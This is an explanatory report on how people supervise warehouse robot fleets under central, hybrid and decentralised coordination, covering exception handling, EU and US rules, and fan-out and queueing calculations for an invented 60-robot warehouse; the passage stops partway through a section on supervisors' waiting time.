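# Human oversight of robot fleets that coordinate without central control: exception reporting and re-planning in warehouses and logistics

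## How robot fleets coordinate and where the supervisor fits

Warehouses, parcel depots and factories use fleets of mobile robots to carry goods between storage, workstations and loading docks. Some robots lift whole shelving units, while others carry a single bin, parcel or pallet. According to *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008), driverless vehicles have worked in warehouses since the 1950s, mostly hauling very heavy loads such as paper rolls and engine blocks. Cheaper radios, computers and robot parts later made much larger fleets practical. The article describes the Kiva system, in which low robots slide under shelving units and bring them to workers. Kiva's first permanent installation opened in 2006, and a large distribution centre might need 500 robots or more.

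Nobody can drive 500 robots by hand, so software assigns tasks to the robots and a few people supervise. A supervisor is a person responsible for several robots at once who sets goals, answers requests and can stop the robots, but does not drive them. Supervisors learn about the fleet mostly through messages. A status report is a routine message about a robot's position, task, battery and health, which the robot sends whether or not anything is wrong. An exception is a signal from a robot that it has met something it cannot handle alone or is not allowed to, such as a fallen carton across its path. Re-planning means changing routes, schedules or task assignments after work has begun. Reassignment is re-planning that moves a task from one robot to another.

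Exceptions make work for other robots as well as for people. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) gives figures for Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm rather than a vehicle, which takes items out of shelving units. From January to March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 actual attempts, or 90.9 per cent. About 19.4 per cent of requests went to people because the software could not plan a pick. Each handover meant an extra trip for the shelving unit, which added to traffic on the floor.

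How much of this a supervisor can see, and how much they can change, depends on where the fleet's decisions happen.

### One order under three kinds of coordination

When a customer buys a bottle of shampoo, a robot must carry the bin that holds it from a rack to a packing station. The fleet has to choose which robot goes, what route it takes, and where it waits afterwards. Schmidt, Reith and colleagues (2020), in *Research on Decentralized Control Strategies for Automated Vehicle-based In-house Transport Systems*, treat these as the basic control problems of any such fleet. They classify solutions by who decides (one controller or many separate units) and by what information the decision uses (knowledge of the whole system or only what is available locally).

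Under central coordination, one planner decides for all the robots. The warehouse management system creates a transport order for the bin, a fleet manager picks the vehicle, and software on the vehicle drives it. SSI Schaefer's *Controls and software for AGVs and AMRs*, a guide from a maker of warehouse equipment, describes this chain. In stricter versions, the planner also fixes the route. If a fallen carton blocks the aisle, the robot stops and reports it, and the planner either sends a new route or gives the bin to another robot. The planner holds the position and task of every robot, so the supervisor's screen can show the whole fleet by copying that data.

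In hybrid coordination, a central system sets goals or releases tasks, and the robots settle the rest among themselves. The shampoo order still goes to a central program, which may also choose the robot, but the robot plans its own path. When the robot meets the carton, it takes another aisle without waiting for permission, and only a late arrival or a changed position shows up in the central program. The program has a record of every order and which robot holds it, but not of the reason for a detour unless the robot reports it.

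*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that gives robots a large share of the coordination. A central layer assigns tasks to teams of robots over a rolling time window, and the members of each team divide up the subtasks as they discover them. The operator can add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or move particular robots to it by hand. In one simulated case, 80 robots completed 30 tasks and 450 subtasks. The setting was disaster relief and similar missions, so the design suggests what hybrid supervision could look like in a warehouse but doesn't show that it works there.

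Under decentralised coordination, no single planner decides for the whole fleet. The Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics (IML) in Dortmund, Germany, built 50 small shuttles on this principle. According to Eureka's *Driverless robots take inspiration from nature*, a software agent tells the shuttles when an order arrives, and they settle over Wi-Fi which of them will take it. Robots in such fleets often share out tasks by auction, with each robot bidding its cost for the trip. The winner fetches the shampoo and exchanges messages with other robots to give way to them. At the blocked aisle, it may turn round or pass the order to a neighbour on the far side of the carton.

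In that last case, no single machine holds the full picture, because each robot stores only its own state and some information about its neighbours. A screen in the control room can assemble a picture from status reports, but each report is slightly old when it arrives, and the reports do not all describe the same moment. A supervisor who saw the order with robot 17 a minute ago may now find it with robot 41, although no person or central program made the change.

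These categories lie along a scale. Schmidt and colleagues stress that no strict line separates central from decentralised systems, and that the literature has no agreed definition of local information. Robots that decide almost everything for themselves may still consult a shared list of waiting tasks. For a supervisor, classifying the whole system is less useful than knowing which component makes each decision and whether that component keeps a record someone can read.

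### Which fleets use which kind

Ocado, a British company that supplies automated grocery warehouses, is close to the central end. Its robots, called bots, run on top of a grid and pull containers up from the stacks underneath. CNN (2021) described them as "not autonomous but orchestrated" by a system that resembles air traffic control and plans their routes. Each bot receives clearance to move to a particular place and signals when it has left a square so that another can enter, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. Ocado Group (2026) reports more than 17,000 bots in total. Its software communicates with them ten times a second and can change a bot's mission mid-journey. No person could follow re-planning at that pace, so a supervisor can fall behind a centrally controlled fleet too, although central control provides one place to look up what changed.

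Orchestration can run outside the building. Ocado used to run it on computers at each site, but in 2020 the company decided to move it to the cloud (LeadDev, 2023).

Amazon has by far the larger fleet. By October 2026 it had more than a million robots, mostly for moving and transport, with only some thousands of arms that handle goods directly, according to Huxiu's report on an Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business. When Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, it had robots at more than 300 sites, an average of roughly 3,000 per site.

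The design of this fleet descends from Kiva, which Amazon bought in 2012. In the 2008 architecture, a central program called the Job Manager receives customer orders and assigns robots, shelving units and workstations to them. A separate software agent for each robot then plans the task, the path and the motion. Wurman and colleagues gave each agent only the information it needed and allowed only one agent to own any important piece of data, which keeps message traffic down. It also means that someone investigating a robot's behavior must look in one place to learn why it was given a job and in another to learn why it took a certain path. By the definitions above, Kiva is a hybrid, but well towards the centralized end, because the robots do not negotiate over who does what.

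Amazon describes its current system similarly. It says Hercules, the robot that now carries the shelving units, makes key decisions about its own movement but takes overall direction from central planning software. DeepFleet, a set of AI models that Amazon introduced in 2025, has not changed that. Amazon presented it as a traffic management system that would cut robots' travel time by 10 per cent. The engineering paper, *DeepFleet* (2025) by Amazon Robotics, still describes a "centralized coordinator" that issues the tasks, and it tests the models on forecasting. The researchers trained four models on records of robot movements and had them predict the next 60 seconds on seven warehouse floors excluded from the training data. The paper presents adaptive routing and rescheduling as uses that could be built on the forecasts.

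The best model in that work drew on each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent. A model that treated the whole floor as an image was off by 187 per cent. The models differed in size and training data, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the researchers' view that congestion, deadlocks and "traffic waves" arise from robots getting in one another's way. A central program can have every task and position and still need a forecast of what the floor will look like in a minute, and the same must be true of the person supervising it.

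Fleets labelled "swarm" are harder to classify. KNAPP, an Austrian maker of warehouse equipment, sells a driverless vehicle called the Open Shuttle. According to Logistics Matters' *Open Shuttles display swarm intelligence*, the vehicles communicate with each other and distribute orders among themselves, but a fleet management system optimises their paths, coordinates them and controls collision avoidance. In KNAPP's related storage product, fleet software monitors all possible routes and selects one for each vehicle, according to Logistics Matters' *New robotic storage system is ideal for SMEs*. On this evidence, the Open Shuttle is a hybrid of central and decentralised control. The word "swarm" is weak evidence of how a fleet is controlled, since Ingenia also uses it for Ocado's bots.

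Fraunhofer IML's LoadRunner has a better claim to be decentralised. It is a flat vehicle, 55 centimetres across, that sorts parcels at up to 10 metres a second and can couple with others to carry bulky loads. Germany Trade & Invest's *Harnessing the Hive* (2025) describes it as having no hierarchy or central command. However, *LoadRunner, a new platform approach on collaborative logistics services* (ten Hompel, Bayhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a shared software platform that receives outside orders and negotiates with individual vehicles over which can carry out each order and how much distance and time it would take. The platform also records the acceptance, completion and payment of every order. The vehicles still make their own driving decisions.

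It also remains a small system. The 2020 demonstrator had eight vehicles. Transport Journal (2022) covered a first sorting trial in Cologne involving the parcel carrier DPD. The claim that 60 vehicles could match a conventional sorting machine comes from simulation, where they handled 13,000 orders an hour at the lower of two acceleration settings, compared with about 12,000 for the machine. The equipment maker KION Group, which has taken up the technology, says on its *LoadRunner* page that swarm robotics "has arrived in warehouses", but Fraunhofer IML's *LoadRunner* still calls the vehicle a prototype.

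Other makers sell decentralised fleets today. Agilox advertises "completely decentralized autonomy" in Robotics & Automation News' *Agilox applies artificial swarm intelligence to its warehouse robots*. In material on the trade site Expo21XX, Safelog promotes operation without a central control centre and says customers can combine it with central systems. Both are sales descriptions and give no engineering account of what happens when two robots need the same aisle.

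Full decentralisation is therefore rarer than suppliers' marketing implies. The two largest fleets described above plan their tasks centrally, and the two swarms whose engineering Fraunhofer has made public had 50 and eight vehicles. In 2020, Schmidt and colleagues found few real-world applications. Ten Hompel and colleagues, who favour the approach, conceded the same year that nobody had yet convincingly shown such systems to be efficient and robust enough for wide industrial use. In 2025, Germany Trade & Invest still described the swarm robotics market as "in its infancy". A buyer can test a supplier's claim of decentralisation by asking what the robots would do if someone switched off the fleet management server during a shift.

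### Why designers decentralise, and what the supervisor pays

One reason to decentralise is that assignment and routing problems become very hard for a central planner to compute as fleets grow. A planner that relies on global information also needs constant updates from every vehicle. According to Ten Hompel and colleagues, centrally coordinating about ten vehicles at 10 metres a second already strains ordinary Wi-Fi. A vehicle at that speed travels a metre in a tenth of a second, so a late instruction can be useless. Ocado does steer whole warehouses centrally at ten messages a second, but it uses its own communications technology and a fixed grid where every bot has a square to itself. The limit evidently depends on speed, layout and radio equipment, and a designer with slow vehicles on marked paths has much less reason to give up central control.

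The advantage seen most often on the floor is fast local repair. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle can settle which one backs up without messaging a distant server. The change is over before a supervisor could have looked at it, so small repairs can only be reviewed afterward, and only if the robots left a usable record. A supervisor could use LoadRunner's ledger to find out which vehicle accepted an order and at what price, but not why that vehicle stood beside a pillar for four minutes.

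Decentralised fleets also avoid a single point of failure. A central controller needs a costly standby system because the whole fleet depends on it, whereas independent robots can carry on when one breaks down. Suppliers may use the phrase "no single point of failure" more narrowly. Wurman and colleagues applied it to Kiva, but their example was a broken robot, which does not stop work across the warehouse as a broken conveyor would. All of Kiva's assignments still depended on one program, the Job Manager.

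The supervisor has no single point from which to control the fleet, for the same reason that the fleet has no single point of failure. A command to halt or change priorities must reach every robot it concerns, and some may act on it later than others. The fleet is also harder to predict. Schmidt and colleagues note that overall behaviour emerges from many independent units reacting to each other, so designers can hardly forecast overall performance. This matters for supervision because people notice trouble by comparing what they see with what they expected.

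Decentralised swarms can compensate for failed robots or links and continue the mission, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Networked Mobile Robotics*, but a lost link can leave the supervisor uninformed. In *MoRoCo*, Tian, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied robots that explore caves and buildings with only short-range radio, where an operator might be completely unaware of progress unless a robot comes back to report. They plan the robots' meetings so that whatever any robot finds reaches an operator within a fixed time. Few warehouses have radio that poor, but a dead spot behind steel racking can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, with robots still working while the screen shows the last data it received. A supervisor therefore needs to be able to tell whether a quiet robot is working normally or has lost contact.

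Decentralised fleets are also easy to enlarge, because a new vehicle can join without a redesign of the central software. Safelog markets this advantage to small firms. But the supervisor's attention does not grow with the fleet, and one person can keep only a limited number of robots working acceptably. Researchers call this limit fan-out.

### The people involved

The supervisor usually works at a desk. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, a 2017 review by Wong and Seet, cites several researchers who hold that robots need human supervision however autonomous they are, because every system eventually makes errors. The review also lists what a supervisor has to keep in mind: each robot's location, identity, task, condition and surroundings, and the progress of the overall job. Switching attention between robots takes effort each time because the supervisor must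 work out the new robot's situation.

In a real warehouse, supervising robots competes with other duties. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) reports that Amazon's operations managers constantly monitor dozens of dashboards while they respond to breakdowns and reallocate resources. Their job is wider than a fleet supervisor's because they also look after staff and buildings. Amazon's response was Project Eluna, an AI system that recommends actions based on live and past data from across a building. Amazon planned to pilot it in Tennessee in late 2025. The company already has central planning software, but a complete picture inside a computer is of limited use to a person who must gather it from dozens of screens.

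Floor technicians clear fallen goods, free stuck robots and swap out faulty ones. Amazon confines robots such as Hercules to areas that only authorised specialists may enter, so a supervisor there cannot send whoever is nearest to move a fallen carton. At Ocado, software checks the data from each bot for signs of wear and alerts engineers before a part fails. Automation can increase the need for this work. Amazon's site in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in late 2024, requires 30 per cent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles. Fortune (2024) reports that journalists touring an Amazon warehouse near Nashville that year had to wait while staff repaired a broken-down robotic system. The supervisor cannot close an exception that needs a technician until one has walked to the problem.

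A remote helper connects to one robot at a time to look through its cameras, confirm what it has detected or drive it out of difficulty. Tian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of request. A request for confirmation needs only a brief exchange of data, while a request for direct assistance occupies the helper until the robot is free, because the connection must hold throughout. On a small site the supervisor may also have to act as remote helper, which leaves nobody watching the rest of the fleet. The employer should decide in advance who takes over supervision at those times, apart from any duties the law imposes.

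### An example warehouse

The calculations from here on use an invented warehouse. Its 60 mobile robots complete 8,000 tasks in an eight-hour shift and raise about 30 exceptions an hour. Each exception takes 90 seconds to handle, and one supervisor is responsible for the whole fleet. The numbers are round, and the fleet is far smaller than those at Amazon's sites.

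## Setting out what the supervisor must be able to see, decide and stop

A person supervising 60 robots from a desk may have very little control over them. Suppose a technician walks into aisle 12 of the example warehouse to free a jammed robot, and the supervisor wants the other 59 robots to stay out. The supervisor needs to know which robots are in the aisle or heading for it, and how old each reported position is. The supervisor also needs enough time to act before the next robot turns in. The command "close aisle 12" must then reach every robot, and each robot must obey it even if it has already won an order from that aisle.

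The supervisor must also have the authority to use the command to close an aisle. If the shift manager complains about every closure because it delays orders, the supervisor will learn to hesitate. An investigator must later be able to establish who closed the aisle and when, what the screen showed at that moment, and which robots confirmed the closure. If any of these requirements is not met, the supervision is largely nominal.

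Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why being "in the loop" does not amount to control. A person may be able to influence one part of a system but not the part that matters, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone with real power over the machine can lack control if they misjudge what it can do. They developed this philosophical account for autonomous weapons and began to extend it to self-driving cars. It can serve as a checklist for warehouses, but it provides no evidence about which designs pass.

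### Control over a plan that nobody made

One of the account's two necessary conditions, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. To meet this condition, the robots must stay out of aisle 12 when a technician is there, and they must do so because the technician is there.

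Good results alone do not show that a supervisor's instruction is working. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Similarly, after a supervisor closes aisle 12, warehouse robots could avoid it all morning only because it is congested. The supervisor would see no robots there and conclude that the closure works, but a robot would drive in once traffic eased.

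The tracking condition does not require a single planner. The reasons may be those of designers, legislators or operators, and any number of machines may stand between those people and the result. A fleet that shares out work by auction can meet the condition if the closure changes how every robot bids. The closure has to reach all 60 robots, because any robot that misses it still endangers the technician.

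Sensible local rules can also produce a result nobody wanted. For example, an urgent order of medicine could be waiting at the far end of the building. Each robot that wins the order soon finds a nearby robot that could do the trip with less travel and passes it on, so the order changes hands nine times and never moves. Every swap reduces the expected travel, as the designer intended, but the fleet fails to respond to the urgency. Someone has to test tracking on the whole fleet, because the rules inside one robot will not reveal this kind of failure.

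The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but regard the commanders as responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a warehouse, the supplier's engineers may know that a robot out of radio contact keeps an old list of closed aisles, and expect the site to deal with that. The supervisor accepts responsibility for the technician but believes that a closure takes effect everywhere at once.

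Tracing can therefore hold even when no single agent made the plan. Suppose robot 41 takes over an order from robot 17 without anyone choosing the swap. Somebody still chose the auction rule, somebody approved it for a building with people in it, and the supervisor started the shift. For tracing to hold, at least one of them must have understood what the rule could do and accepted responsibility for it. The employer should decide who that is before the fleet starts work.

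Naming a supervisor just to have someone to blame would not satisfy the condition, because a formal duty without training and understanding leaves the gap open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that operators must check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, as pilots do before a flight, and that designers must make such checks possible. For example, a supervisor could close one aisle at the start of each shift and see whether every robot confirms the closure.

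### Matching each decision to the time available

Even a well-informed supervisor cannot control an event that ends before they can react. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, argue that meaningful control depends on when a decision is made and how long people have to consider it, as well as on who makes it. They recommend deciding in advance when people will step in. Their guidelines are based on a literature review and two expert workshops, with participants from fields such as healthcare and defence, so they have not yet been shown to work in warehouses.

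A designer can apply the idea by comparing the time left before harm or serious delay occurs with the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide and get a command to the robots.

In the example warehouse, 8,000 tasks in eight hours means a new task every 3.6 seconds, so the supervisor cannot approve assignments one by one. An exception that arrives just after another one waits 90 seconds for its turn, and the supervisor finishes dealing with it three minutes after it arrives. Any decision sent to the supervisor as an exception must therefore be able to wait three minutes without harm, and longer if several requests are ahead of it.

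Collisions happen too quickly for a supervisor to intervene. If a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead of a robot moving at 2 metres a second, the robot reaches them in three-quarters of a second, so only its own safety system can act in time. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman favours keeping that system separate from the AI that navigates.

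Stopping a robot can give a person time to decide. A safe stop is a halt in a state and place that create no new danger. A robot that has stopped safely can often wait several minutes for an answer. Stopping fails where the halt itself does harm, for example in front of a fire exit.

The table below applies this to the example warehouse. The times are assumptions, and a real site would have to measure its own.

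| Decision | Time available | Who decides | What the supervisor needs to see | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person in the robot's path | Under 1 second | The robot's safety system | The stop and its location, afterwards | Keep the robot stopped and send a technician |
| Give way to another robot in an aisle | 2 to 10 seconds | The two robots | Nothing, unless they are still there after a minute | Send one of them to a safe position |
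| Pass a routine order to another robot | 10 to 60 seconds | The robots, within limits set by the site | Which robot now holds the order | Withdraw the order or block further swaps |
| Close an aisle after a carton falls | 3 to 10 minutes, if nearby robots stop or turn back by themselves | The supervisor | The blockage, the robots near it and any people there | Close the aisle and send a technician |
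| Reopen the aisle | No fixed deadline | The supervisor | The technician's confirmation that everyone is out | Reopen the aisle or keep it closed |
| Put one lorry's orders first | 30 minutes to 2 hours | The supervisor, with the shift manager | Orders likely to miss the lorry, and orders the change would delay | Change the priorities |
| Change speed limits or the rules for swapping orders | Days | The site's safety manager, with the supplier | Records of past stops, near misses and delays | Request a change and report problems |

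The consequences of a mistake matter as well as the time available. Closing an aisle wrongly delays a few orders, but reopening one wrongly can send a robot towards a technician. The supervisor should therefore be free to close an aisle on suspicion but should reopen it only on confirmation. A supervisor might have time to approve some order swaps during a quiet spell, but this would gain little and take attention away from aisle 12.

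### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

EU law now defines part of the supervisor's job. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), on EUR-Lex, sets the safety requirements that machines must meet before manufacturers place them on the EU market. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Machines already placed on the market under the old directive by then may remain on sale, so many warehouses will keep running robots designed under the earlier rules.

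The regulation covers "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines with a mode in which they ensure their own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function, a device through which a remote person receives information or alerts and gives the machine limited orders.

The information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. It must also alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require them to step in.

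The supervisory function may allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, and move it to a safe position and a safe state. It may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this restriction prevents the supervisor from stopping a robot that is out of view, even though losing sight of a robot is a good reason to stop it. A designer can avoid this problem by making the robot stop itself when the supervisor's view of it fails.

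The robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when it receives an order through the supervisory function, so a mistaken command to start must not make it hit a person. It must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires both.

If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. Depending on what "active" means, this rule could stop a decentralised fleet from carrying on when a server or radio link fails. The regulation describes supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor probably does not have to watch constantly. A server failure that blanks every screen probably makes the function inactive. It is unclear whether the function is also inactive for a robot that spends 20 seconds in a radio dead spot.

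The words "where relevant" are also open to interpretation. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the trade association of Europe's agricultural machinery makers, describes the supervisory function as a "possibility". But the regulation itself uses "shall", which makes the function mandatory wherever it is relevant, so a manufacturer that leaves it out should be able to explain why its robots do not need it.

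### One machine or sixty

Most of these requirements fit one machine with one supervisor. A map and a camera might give a complete and accurate view of a single robot, but nobody can take in that much detail about 60 robots at once. The regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. Its ergonomic rules discourage constant watching by requiring manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, autonomous machines must also communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. For one robot, that could mean a light or a spoken warning. The regulation does not explain how to do this when 60 robots keep renegotiating their plan.

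The law treats several machines as one if a manufacturer has arranged and controlled them "so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end. The risk assessment must then include dangers that arise from their interactions. If machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous.

A centrally planned fleet can easily fit this description. A decentralised fleet is a harder case because its robots pursue a common end without a single controller. Robots designed to share tasks should probably count as a whole, since a rule about interactions would otherwise miss the fleets that depend on interactions most. When a site mixes robots from two suppliers, each supplier may have assessed only its own machines, so the purchase contract should name who makes the joint assessment.

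It is also unclear where commands such as closing an aisle or changing priorities belong, since they are not among the actions that the supervisory function is permitted to allow. Presumably they belong to separate fleet software, but a supplier that puts everything on one screen will need to show where the supervisory function ends. Another technical problem is how a stop command travels through a fleet without a central controller.

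The records required by law will not explain most re-planning either. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Logs of interventions and of safety software versions must remain available for five years. Both sets of records are only for demonstrating conformity when an authority asks. Neither has to show why an order moved from robot 17 to robot 41, so a site that wants this record must ask for it when it buys the fleet.

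### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). The provider can build in the oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

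Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a safe halt. An explanatory recital to the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*) also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. One example would be a limit on how often robots may swap an urgent order.

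Article 14 will mostly not apply directly to warehouse robots, though. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Council of the European Union (2026) print of the amendment describes such systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

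Similar duties should come through machinery law instead. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

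The provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This omission matters a good deal to supervisors. Warehouse employers still have general duties under workplace safety law, but the transfer will not bind them to the AI Act's explicit requirement that supervisors have the necessary authority.

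The new requirements will also cover only some of the software in a fleet. A learned vision system that detects people and triggers the brakes is a clear candidate, because it performs a safety function. The amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, so a program that shortens routes seems to be exempt. But AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If the protection of a technician in aisle 12 depends on the route planner keeping robots out of the closed aisle, the supplier would struggle to argue that the planner is only an efficiency tool. Physical barriers and reliable detection on each robot would weaken the case for treating the planner as a safety component.

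Article 14 can still apply directly to other software in the building. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in employment, including AI that allocates tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A fleet program that sends more bins to the fastest human pickers could qualify. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that remain directly under the Act. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

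### Industry standards and US workplace law

Laws set the aims, and technical standards give engineers more of the detail. ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes many warehouse robots. It covers braking, speed, detection of people and emergency stops. It also sets different protective measures for different zones of the site. For example, robots may need to slow down where there is too little clearance for a person to escape, and only authorised staff may enter fenced zones. A buyer in the EU should ask which edition the manufacturer followed and whether that edition gives a legal presumption of conformity under the new regulation.

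The US counterpart for industrial mobile robots is the R15.08 series. Part 1 (2020) is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 (2023) is for the integrators who combine robots, software and a building into a working system. This division suits fleets better than a single-vehicle standard because the integrator must consider the site and how the robots work together. Neither ISO 3691-4 nor R15.08 sets staffing levels, and compliance does not show that one supervisor can cope with 60 robots. Separate standards cover alarm management.

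US workplace law is more general. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, has no standard specific to warehouse robot fleets. The "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. R15.08 is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised.

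Other OSHA rules apply to parts of the work. The rule on powered industrial trucks requires employers to train and evaluate operators, which is hard to apply when a truck has no driver. The lockout rule requires staff to isolate a machine from its energy sources before servicing that could expose them to unexpected movement. In aisle 12, the technician can lock out the jammed robot and still be in the path of 59 others. The employer must also protect the technician from those, by closing the aisle or putting up a barrier.

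None of these laws and standards sets a ratio of robots to supervisors, so an employer has to work one out from the demands of the job.

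## Working out how many robots one person can supervise

An employer can estimate how many robots one supervisor can handle, called the fan-out, from two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works unaided before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to bring the performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich used these times to estimate fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

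### Neglect time and interaction time

In the example warehouse, 60 robots raise 30 exceptions an hour, so each robot works for about two hours between exceptions. NT is therefore 120 minutes, and IT is 90 seconds, or 1.5 minutes. Each robot goes through a cycle of 121.5 minutes and needs the supervisor for 1.5 of them. In the remaining 120 minutes the supervisor could help 80 other robots, which makes 81 in all:

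fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 1.5 + 1 = 81

By the formula, one person can supervise more robots if the robots work alone for longer or if helping them takes less time, but a change that improves one time can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the orders could take so long that the person gains nothing. They also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, so a buyer who compares two suppliers on this measure should also check how much work the robots complete.

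*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, applied an equivalent formula to times measured in pilot sessions. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Sending a charged drone back into the air took about 5 seconds, taking manual control 38 seconds and re-planning a route 51 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs, so the figures imply a fan-out of roughly ten drones. The fan-out would have been far lower if every interaction had involved re-planning.

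In the warehouse, 81 robots is an upper limit for one supervisor. To reach it, the supervisor would have to work every minute of the shift, and each request for help would have to arrive just as the supervisor finished with the previous one.

### What happens when requests overlap

Exceptions arrive irregularly, so some robots have to queue. Thirty exceptions an hour, at 90 seconds each, take 45 minutes to handle, so the supervisor's utilisation is 75 per cent. Utilisation here means the share of time spent handling robots, not counting time spent watching them.

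The standard formula for the average wait in a single-server queue assumes that exceptions arrive at random and independently of one another, and that handling times vary widely, with many short and a few long. It also assumes that the supervisor takes requests in order of arrival and never leaves the desk.

average wait = utilisation × handling time / (1 − utilisation) = 0.75 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 4.5 minutes

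Including the 90 seconds of help, a robot stands idle for an average of six minutes per exception, and on average three of the 60 robots are stopped at any moment. A quarter of the robots that need help get it immediately, while about one in seven waits more than ten minutes. In the earlier table of decisions, a supervisor had at most ten minutes to close an aisle after a carton fell.

The table below shows how quickly the wait grows as exceptions increase. Each still takes 90 seconds on average.

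| Exceptions an hour | Utilisation of one supervisor | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, two supervisors sharing the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 28 | 70% | 3.5 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 28.5 minutes | 26 seconds |

A second supervisor cuts the wait from 4.5 minutes to about 15 seconds because a robot now queues only when both people are busy. The gain in output is small. The average number of stopped robots falls from three to just under one, so the warehouse recovers the work of about two robots for one person's wage. Hiring is easier to justify where a stopped robot blocks an aisle for others, or where one supervisor's break would leave nobody at the desk.

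Two of the assumptions are worth checking against a site's own records. One is that exceptions arrive at a constant rate. A stopped robot raises no new exceptions, so the rate falls as more robots stop. If each of the 60 robots works for an average of 120 minutes between exceptions, allowing for this reduces the wait from 4.5 minutes to about 3.3. The simple formula therefore somewhat overestimates the wait for a small fleet, and more so near full load.

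The spread of handling times can matter far more. If every exception took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait would be 2 minutes 15 seconds. If nine exceptions in ten took 30 seconds and the tenth took ten and a half minutes, because the supervisor had to drive the robot out of a corner by camera, the average wait would rise to more than 11 minutes. The average handling time would still be 90 seconds and utilisation would still be 75 per cent. A site may therefore gain more by handing its few long jobs to a remote helper than by taking a few seconds off the short ones.

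Neither calculation covers a surge, in which many robots need help for the same reason.

### Delays that begin before anyone notices

A queue formula takes for granted that the supervisor knows who is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that machines also wait because nobody has realised they need attention. They added a waiting time (WT) to the fan-out formula:

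fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

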